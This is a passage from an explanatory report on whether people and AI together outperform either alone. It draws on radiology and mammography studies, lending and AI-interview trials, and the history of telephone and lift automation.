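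Riedl and Weidmann attribute this to the back-and-forth of conversation. They applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and its explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who did not. The tasks in the two datasets also differed, so conversation may not be the only cause. Both chat models date from 2024, and people can add little to a model that answers nearly every question correctly.

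The conversations also showed that working well with AI is partly a separate skill from working well alone. People who did best alone tended to do well with the AI, but the correlation was far from perfect. A firm that picks reviewers by testing how well they do the job without AI may therefore miss some of the best ones.

### Radiologists with AI advice

Many of these experiments used students or online workers, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read the chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, and others with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each condition, or both. The AI was trained only on X-rays. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each reading with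 the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its advice did not improve their accuracy on average and made them about 4% slower. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. The advice improved accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

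Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing benefit to two errors. One was that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26, where 1 means taking the evidence at face value. This error alone would not have made their assessments less accurate, because they would still have adjusted them in the right direction, though not far enough.

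The more damaging error was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of the radiologist's own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 60%. If the AI also estimates 60% because of the same shadow, the chance is still 60%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and arrives at 69%. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas someone who allowed for the shared evidence would have lowered them.

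Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. The problem arises even when reviewers are trying, so the effort models of Athey and colleagues would not have predicted it.

The researchers then calculated who should read each case, given the AI's estimate and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases were best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its estimate. Few were best read by a radiologist with AI advice, though many more would have been if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. The best arrangement for these radiologists was therefore close to exception handling. This arrangement depends on radiologists having information that the AI lacks. The AI model dates from 2019 and read only images, so a system that also reads the patient's notes could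 reduce the radiologists' advantage.

### When the person and the AI share evidence

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out how good an AI must be before this double counting makes it more accurate alone than with a person. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues. The precision of an estimate, τ, is one divided by the variance of its errors, and it rises with the number of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each estimate is but treats the two as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice.

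If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the person's and τ_A the AI's, the average squared errors are

Person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

Person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the penalty for overlap. The table gives the errors when λ is 0.45 and both τ₀ and τ_H are 1. Its final column is for a perfect reasoner, who knows which clues are shared and counts each of them once.

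| AI's precision (person's = 1) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, reasoning perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |

The pair does best in the first two rows. In the third, a person who double-counts makes the AI's answer worse. The AI does best alone once its precision exceeds about 1.55. With an overlap of 67%, that threshold falls to about 1.10, and an AI with a precision below 0.68 makes the person do worse than they would alone. When the overlap is above 75%, the pair is never the best choice, and the firm should use whichever of the two is more precise.

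A perfect reasoner always adds value, however good the AI becomes, provided they have at least one clue that it lacks. In this model, the case for removing the person therefore comes entirely from how people use the AI. But the added value may be so small that few firms would pay a salary for it. In the table's last row, the AI has 90% of the person's clues, and perfect reasoning reduces the error only from 0.333 to 0.331.

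Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. They suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, or training AI to predict what people miss. Moehring, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment, suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI could help a team more if it used information the person had not seen. Choosing that AI makes sense only if the firm intends to keep the person, because the AI performs worse on its own.

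### Why there is no safe rule for combining two opinions

Even when a person and an AI both judge their own uncertainty perfectly, combining their predictions can give worse results than using either alone. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) consider a person and an AI who are both calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A fixed rule turns their two probabilities into a yes or a no. They proved that any such rule will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it almost always follows the same one.

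Suppose a loan officer and an AI each estimate the chance that 24 borrowers will repay.

| Borrowers | Officer's estimate | AI's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 40% | Defaulted |
| 7 | 70% | 100% | Repaid |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Repaid |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | Defaulted |
| 7 | 100% | 70% | Repaid |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Repaid |

The officer and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the officer gives ten borrowers a 70% chance of repaying, and seven of them repay. If each predicts repayment whenever the chance is above 50%, each is right about 19 of the 24 borrowers. A natural way to combine their predictions is to follow whichever is more confident, meaning further from 50%. But for six borrowers, one gives a 70% chance and the other 40%. The rule follows the 70% and predicts repayment, and none of the six repay. It is right about only 18 of the 24 borrowers, fewer than either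 the officer or the AI alone.

A lender with good records could do much better. It would see that everyone with one estimate of 70% and one of 40% had defaulted, refuse those loans, and get all 24 right. Pairs can therefore succeed despite the theorem, but the firm needs data on how the two sets of judgements relate and can't rely on the confidence expressed in each.

Peng and colleagues identify one form of collaboration that is always safe, which is to follow one party unless the other is certain. A reviewer who overrides the software only for obvious mistakes comes close to this. But the guarantee holds only if the reviewer is right whenever they are certain, and real reviewers are sometimes certain and wrong.

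### People who adjust an algorithm's decisions

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether letting people adjust an algorithm's decisions makes them more willing to use it, and how this affects accuracy. They asked 292 students to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to accept it unchanged, and others could adjust it. The researchers told the students that the two sources were equally accurate, and chose recommendations that were almost identical.

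*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment in which students chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to change recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did change the ones with large errors, they made smaller adjustments. A firm that employs a reviewer mainly to catch serious mistakes wants the opposite.

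The students also changed the algorithm's recommendations less often than the nearly identical ones from people, which is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output that one's own check should have rejected. Their failure to correct large errors, however, occurred with both sources, and may be less common among experts. The students had only short profiles to go on, while a doctor or loan officer often knows something that the software doesn't.

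Outside the laboratory, officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The officials see the software's assessment first and then press a button to confirm or modify it. The agreement rate alone doesn't prove automation bias, because careful officials would also agree often if the software were usually right about low-risk prisoners. But careful officials would probably have rejected more of its positive predictions.

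Radiologists gave their AI too little weight, and the students changed their algorithm too rarely. Both findings can hold, because someone can distrust a system on average and still accept its worst mistakes. Telling reviewers to trust AI either more or less would not correct this pattern.

### Feedback and practice

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Participants were told whether they had been right in only ten of the papers.

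With feedback, pairs scored slightly above the better of the person or AI alone (g = 0.12), and without it they scored below (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may make an AI more persuasive whether or not its answers are right, and feedback would let people learn which explanations to believe. This could be why the 2024 analysis found no benefit from explanations on average.

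The evidence for a positive effect is still weak. Both estimates with feedback are consistent with zero, and the estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 results. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that establishing a causal effect would require new experiments.

In three experiments with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had useful signals to learn from. That brings the pair's score up to the AI's, but a person who has learned to agree with the AI adds little to it. To make the pair more accurate than the AI alone, the person would have to learn when to overrule it. This is difficult in many workplaces. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants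 it rejected would have repaid.

### Wages, rare errors and responsibility

These experiments usually compare scores and leave out the cost of the person's time. In the bird task, the pair gave 17 more correct answers on 100 pictures than the AI alone. If a person's time cost 50 cents a picture, each extra correct answer would cost about $2.94. A pair that is no more accurate than people alone can also be worth having if it is faster. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised comparison by Guido and colleagues in which people with AI screened cancer patients as accurately as people working by hand and took much less time.

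Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be sensible to keep people even where AI is more accurate, if they prevent rare but very expensive errors. Suppose an AI handling 10,000 cases makes 500 mistakes that cost $100 each and two that cost $100,000 each, for a total of $250,000. If adding a reviewer leads to 700 small mistakes but only one large one, the total falls to $170,000. The reviewer makes the results less accurate but saves $80,000, before wages. Real reviewers may miss the large mistakes, as Sele and Chugunova's students did. An experiment with 30 cases would almost certainly not include an error that occurs once in 5,000 cases.

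Short experiments can't show what happens when an AI repeats the same mistake for months. A person who notices the mistake once can have it fixed for every later case, so that person is more valuable than a score for individual decisions implies. But over that time, people who mostly monitor may lose the skill to notice it.

Participants also don't usually have to answer for the result. A radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment might have missed a bonus, but no patient could sue. Where the law or an employer requires a person to make the final decision, a hospital can choose only between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it. Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation, which compares those two options, the appropriate measure in such cases. In both meta-analyses, people with AI did better on average than people without it, though Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gained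 nothing from the AI.

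## Trials and natural experiments in lending, hiring and cancer screening

Lenders, recruiters and hospitals have compared people with AI on real cases. The best of these studies randomly assigned each case to a person or the software. Others rely on natural experiments, in which a rule or an outside event happens to divide similar cases between the two.

### Car loans decided by software or by staff

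In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched software that decided, with no person involved, whether to lend and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned each application either to the software or to its underwriters, the staff who judge applications. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

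Slides from an earlier presentation, also called *Rise of the Machines* (2021), give the figures behind those percentages. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans had a profit rate of 26.4%, and the software's rate was 2.7 percentage points higher. The software's default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted. The software also charged about 0.44 points more interest, so part of its advantage came from higher prices rather than from choosing better borrowers.

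The underwriters and the software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's hardly changed. The software's profit rate was 4.1 points higher than the underwriters' among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, and 1.9 points higher among the quarter with the highest. This is evidence against exception handling, which usually sends difficult cases to people, because those were the cases people handled worst at this lender.

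The underwriters' incentives explain some of the gap. The lender required special permission and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for each deal, and they could still offer a good price just below that limit. Their loans just below the limit went to riskier borrowers than the software's and carried lower interest rates. After 36 months, the software's loans in this range had a default rate eight points lower and a profit rate 7.5 points higher. A lender might close some of this gap without automation by paying underwriters for loans that borrowers repay.

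The experiment had no group in which underwriters saw the software's recommendation before deciding. It therefore compares fully automated lending decisions with human ones, and can't show whether underwriters using the software would have done better than the software alone. Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2020) in which human discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations.

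### The same market after COVID-19

Many car lenders now screen every application with software, which approves some, rejects others and passes the rest to a credit analyst. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examined 4.5 million new-car loans from 2018 to 2022. The data come from reports that American lenders must file when they package loans for sale to public investors. These reports show whether a person or software approved each loan.

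Software approved 84% of the loans, but only seven of the 16 lenders that Khoei names relied almost entirely on it. Eight used both software and people, and one, Fifth Third Bank, used only people. The automated share barely changed over the five years, even though the technology was improving quickly.

Analysts receive the harder cases, so directly comparing default rates on loans approved by analysts and by software would be misleading. Khoei therefore used credit-score thresholds at two lenders. At Nissan's finance company, the chance that software approved a loan jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 at 700. A borrower with a score of 721 is hardly a better risk than one with 719, but is more likely to have received an automated decision.

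Suppose that crossing a threshold raises the automated share of loans by ten percentage points and the default rate by half a point. If nothing else changes at the threshold, the extra defaults must come from the tenth of borrowers whose loans became automated, so their default rate rose by five points. This calculation multiplies the measured difference in defaults by ten, along with any random error in it.

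Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human decisions. Afterwards, automated loans did worse near the thresholds. Khoei also compared lenders that used only automated decisions with lenders that used both kinds, and again found that results worsened under full automation.

| Time since the loan | Extra defaults on automated loans near the thresholds | Extra defaults at fully automated lenders |
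|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.6 points |

The threshold estimates are very uncertain. The 14.3-point difference in default rates could be anything from about 2 to 26 points, and the finding of no difference before the pandemic has a similar margin of error. The 14.3-point difference also cannot be typical of automated loans. Only 2.7% of all loans near the thresholds defaulted within 36 months, and loans made before the pandemic defaulted more often than that, so the later loans must have defaulted less often. If a third of the later loans had defaulted 14.3 points more often than the others, the average for the later loans would have been nearly 5%. The estimate can apply only to borrowers whose scores determined whether a person or an automated system judged them.

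The comparison between lenders gives more believable estimates, but it measures the change in the gap between their default rates, not the size of the gap. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of loans from fully automated lenders defaulted within 36 months, against 8.3% at mixed lenders, which had riskier customers. The gap then moved 2.6 percentage points against the automated lenders. Pandemic relief payments may explain some of this shift, if they helped the mixed lenders' riskier customers more. Khoei adjusted for borrowers' incomes and credit scores, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

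Khoei's explanation is that the software kept applying rules learned before the pandemic. Relief programmes had inflated many credit scores, and analysts could discount those scores or expect layoffs in the worst-hit industries. Consistent with this, loans approved by people became smaller relative to the car's value than loans approved by software, but the data don't include the analysts' reasons. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. The gap near the thresholds narrowed in the third year, probably because lenders had by then retrained their models on newer data.

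### Why the two lending studies are compatible

Jansen and colleagues studied ordinary times, but Khoei found the software's disadvantage only after a shock. The borrowers also differed. Those near Khoei's thresholds had an average credit score of 722, and Khoei notes that the software's advantage in the earlier experiment was concentrated among people with lower scores.

The results for risky borrowers are harder to reconcile. In the randomised experiment, people did worst with these borrowers. During the pandemic, fully automated lenders did worst with them, and after 12 months the lenders' disadvantage was 2.6 points larger for borrowers with below-average credit scores. Both results make sense if risky borrowers are the hardest to predict. A model trained on many similar cases would then help most with these borrowers while past patterns hold, and do the most damage when they don't.

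How much this matters to a lender depends on how often shocks occur. For a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $10,000 on each default, software that lowers the default rate by 1.6 percentage points saves $16 million in a normal year, and software that raises it by 2.6 points costs $26 million in a crisis year. Automation then saves money on average unless more than about three years in eight are crisis years. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different lenders, and the second compares full automation with a mixture of people and software instead of with people alone. Even if automation saves money on average, one bad year could bankrupt a lender.

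Keeping some underwriters could protect a lender in such a year, but only if they can take on more cases when it comes. Khoei reports that mixed lenders moved just 2.6% of their loans from software to people. The source table labels this figure as a comparison with fully automated lenders, so its exact meaning is unclear, but the automated share across the market also hardly changed. Existing underwriters had little spare time, and training new ones was slow. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to take over the work, but they could still stop lending. Khoei cites a study by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) in which online business lenders reduced or halted lending in March 2020 when their models became unreliable.

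### Job interviews conducted by AI

In a recruitment trial, AI conducted some of the interviews and people made the decisions that followed. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly divided the 67,056 eligible ones into three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group, a conversational voice AI interviewed the second, and applicants in the third could choose between the two. The AI said at the start of each call that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

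| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Only 15% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 13% had predicted better retention.

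Recruiters gave higher scores to the AI's interviews than to their own, mostly by awarding a middle score where they might have awarded a low one, but this generosity alone probably does not explain the additional offers. If recruiters had only lowered their standards, the people they hired should have left sooner. Instead, 60.1% of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview were still employed a month after starting, against 56.5% after a human interview. In the paper's current version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

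The AI seems to have collected more useful information because it was more consistent. It covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Some of the difference arose because recruiters could end an interview early when an applicant was plainly unsuitable. In 5% of the AI's interviews the applicant refused to keep talking to it, and in 7% the AI failed technically.

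Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose to be interviewed by the AI rather than a person. The AI could interview them at any hour, often straight after the invitation, so this may show a preference for convenience more than for AI. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores on average, so a company that offers the choice can't compare the two groups fairly without adjusting for test scores.

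Recruiters made every hiring decision in the trial, after reviewing the interview recording or transcript and the results of a language and reasoning test. The company had automated only one step of the recruiter's job, the interview. When the AI did the interview, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test than when they had done it themselves. The trial can't show whether an AI that also made the decisions would have hired equally good people.

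The remaining human step became the bottleneck. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The AI saved only a few hours in scheduling, so the whole process took a median of 22 days with AI interviews and 19 with human ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. These times include waiting as well as work, so they don't measure how many hours recruiters spent on each review.

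That gap affects the cost comparison. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. Their estimates leave out the extra time a recruiter needs to review an interview that someone else conducted. At the lowest AI price, the saving is $1.18 an interview, which would disappear if the extra reviewing took a recruiter half as long as conducting the interview.

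*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, lists among the trial's limits that it covered a single company and one kind of entry-level job. Jabarian, who accepted an unpaid advisory position at the company after the study ended, says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that AI interviewers are, for now, probably suited to jobs with many applicants and a standard set of questions.

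### Mammograms with one radiologist or two

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could reduce second readings without missing more cancers. They randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI.

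In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The AI never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her mammogram.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with ordinary double reading. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years. Interval cancers matter because they tend to be aggressive, whereas a programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing cancers that would have done little harm. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

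There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a 12% lower rate per woman screened. The difference was not statistically significant. But the trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not make matters worse, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The data rule out an increase of more than 18%, so the AI narrowly met that standard.

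Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. With double reading, 100 mammograms need 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so only about one mammogram in eight would have had a second reader. This arrangement could save at most 50% of readings, if every mammogram had one reader.

The Swedish radiologists did better with AI, whereas those in the chest X-ray experiment gained nothing from its advice. One possible reason is that the Swedish system also chose which mammograms needed a second look. The trial tested this selection together with the system's markings, so it can't separate their effects. It also had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it is evidence that AI helped the radiologists but leaves open whether they and the AI together did better than the AI would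 have alone. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the system.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

A screening programme can save more than half of the reading work only if it lets AI clear some women without a radiologist. Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this on 31,301 women in Spain between 2022 and 2024. They used a form of exception handling in which the software labelled low-risk scans as normal without human review, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The researchers also put every scan through ordinary double reading so they could compare the two methods on the same women.

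Radiologists' workload was 64% lower with the AI method. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, while the share of women recalled for further tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The programme would therefore recall about seven more women for each additional cancer found.

Radiologists read all the scans in which the AI method found cancer, because a scan that the software labels normal can't lead to a detection. The higher total means that the extra cancers radiologists found with AI support outnumbered those missed through automatic clearance. It doesn't mean that the software judged the cleared scans better than a radiologist would have. In the trial, two radiologists also read every scan under the ordinary method, a safeguard that a programme in routine use would lack.

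Old records give a better idea of what automatic clearance could miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI system to Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021. If the system had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores, it would have cleared 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or about one for every 6,700 examinations cleared. It would also have cleared 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, but the radiologists had not caught those at screening either, so they would not have been additional misses.

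The most direct test of AI without radiologists is the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI and radiologists read the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that, compared with two radiologists, AI alone detected 98% as many cancers (margin of error 93% to 104%) and one radiologist plus AI detected 104% as many. The radiologist may therefore have added about 6% to what the AI found alone, but the margins of error overlap, so the true figure could be close to zero. A screening programme could reasonably decide that even a small gain justifies paying for one radiologist, since each extra detection may save a life.

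AI seems to be better at clearing healthy women than at deciding whom to recall. In a study that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes, between 99.8% and 99.9% of the women whom AI rated low-risk were free of cancer, about the same as for radiologists. These rates are high partly because cancer is rare. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, a system that cleared everyone would be right 99.4% of the time. The AI recalled significantly more women than the radiologists did, with more false alarms. These results favour using software to clear the low-risk scans and people to judge the rest, which resembles the best arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for chest X-rays.

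One company, Oxipit, has European approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that hospitals in the United Kingdom can't legally use it this way because a person must sign each report. They estimate that the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, so the rule delays reports. Patients may still prefer the rule. In a survey the paper cites, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported AI working alone.

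Even where it is legal, the software may save less work than its accuracy suggests. Nash and colleagues report that such systems can catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but at that setting they correctly identify only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If 600 of every 1,000 X-rays are normal, the software would clear between 168 and 402 of them. Radiologists would still read most of the 1,000, and those X-rays would be harder on average. Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray will become less confident about calling one normal.

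A hospital that stops reading the X-rays its software clears loses its usual way of finding the software's mistakes, which is to compare two reports on the same scan. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample, but the sample would have to be large. If one in 1,000 cleared X-rays had been cleared wrongly, a check of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes, and the hospital would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

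## How telephone, lift, bank and stock-exchange work was automated

Trials last months or a few years, too short to show whether people keep their role alongside a machine. Telephone exchanges, lifts, banks and stock exchanges have longer records. In all four, people and machines shared the work for decades. Machines now connect local telephone calls and run lifts on their own, but people still share the work at bank counters and the New York Stock Exchange.

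### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical telephone switch in 1889. The local operator was allegedly a competitor's wife who was redirecting his calls. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why this took so long. AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. Operators were more than half its workforce, so it had a great deal of labour to save.

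For the first few decades, mechanical switches weren't good enough to replace telephone operators. AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s found no real savings and no improvement in service. Operators were fast and accurate by then, and the switches didn't match their connection times and error rates until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending the switches for large cities, where they expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

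The other obstacle was that operators did much more than connect calls. An "A" operator took the caller's request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the destination. The "A" operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance connections and helped callers who gave a wrong number or were cut off. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and accounts assuming that an operator would handle every call.

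Removing the operator therefore meant changing nearly everything else. Customers needed telephones with dials, new numbers, new directories and lessons in dialling. Exchanges needed rewiring and sometimes new buildings, as well as other ways to provide emergency help and record calls. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial to let them enter the first letters of the name. Converting an exchange took two or three years of preparation, although the final switch took only minutes.

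Feigenbaum and Gross describe connecting calls as an "integral task", one that interacts with all the firm's other activities, and they use a formal model to show why a firm might automate nothing until it can change everything at once. They reject the simpler explanation that the operator's job bundled tasks that were hard to separate, because AT&T did separate them, giving the leftover tasks to other workers once the machines arrived.

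### Why large cities switched first

These obstacles explain the first 30 years better than the next 60, when AT&T already had a working method. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the later delay mainly to the size of local markets. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. In a large city, operators had to learn more exchange names and reach more switchboard positions, and more calls had to pass through several operators. A machine might therefore save very little in a small town even if it was well worth buying in Chicago.

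The order in which cities switched fits this explanation. The table groups cities by when they first had dial service, using data that Feigenbaum and Gross collected from newspapers and company records.

| First dial service | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,800 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,900 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,100 |
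| After 1940 | 2,660 | 4,100 |

Their model makes the stronger assumption that the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, so that doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the cost. This is probably too steep, since operators connect only the calls that people make. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the country grew about tenfold, but the industry's employment grew only fivefold. Dial equipment explains some of that difference, but not the part that arose before 1919.

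In its records, AT&T also gave a shortage of operators and rising wages as reasons for automating. Yet cities where more young women already had jobs did not switch earlier, which suggests that local labour shortages were not the main cause. AT&T had also partly caused the shortage by hiring mostly young, white, American-born women as operators.

AT&T had a reason to automate quickly even though it was a regulated monopoly, because regulators set its prices to give it a return on its capital, which rewarded spending on equipment. Other countries were no faster. In the United Kingdom, where the state ran the telephones, the first automatic exchange opened in 1912 and the last manual one closed in 1976. In Australia, the change took place between 1912 and 1991.

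### What happened to the operators

For most of this period, telephone companies typically used a form of exception handling, in which machines connected local calls and operators dealt with long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the switch to dial. Those who remained were older on average, which is consistent with the remaining work being harder. Telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and managers, but their total local workforce fell by about 30%.

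Nationally, however, the number of operators kept growing. The census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross use imply about 140,000 in the telephone industry in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930. The economics blog Conversable Economist puts the number at about 350,000 in 1950, with perhaps another million people working switchboards in offices, hotels and factories. By then, most of AT&T's telephones had dials. Demand for calls grew so fast that the total number of operators rose even as dialling replaced them in one city after another. The job has since almost disappeared, so the high employment of 1950 was a poor guide to its future.

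Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed individual operators to see how the change affected them. Women are hard to trace between censuses because many changed their names when they married, so the study used family trees that genealogists had built online. It traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that still had manual exchanges.

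Operators whose exchanges switched to dial were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other work in the telephone industry, while older women were especially likely to stop working. Turnover among operators reached 40% a year, so many would have left anyway. But telephone work was one of the few jobs then open to women that could become a career.

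Younger women who reached working age after the switch did better. The number working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, but their overall employment rate did not fall. More became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed them before, and others took lower-paid jobs in food service. This adjustment was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. The long changeover helped the industry's future workers more than its existing ones, because the jobs in any one town still disappeared almost at once.

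Telephone errors did little harm, which made it easier to do without an operator. A caller who reached a wrong number knew at once and could try again. When operators connected calls, a wrong connection was usually the company's mistake, but after the switch to dial, many wrong numbers were the caller's own. AT&T still had to correct faults in its equipment, but no one needed to approve each call.

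### Lifts that passengers would not ride alone

Lifts lost their operators too, even though a mistake in a lift could kill someone. Passenger-controlled lifts had appeared in private houses and small blocks of flats by the end of the nineteenth century. According to an account broadcast by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), the driverless lift arrived in 1900, and people hated it and stepped back out to look for the operator. On this account, public distrust was the main reason adoption was delayed by about 50 years.

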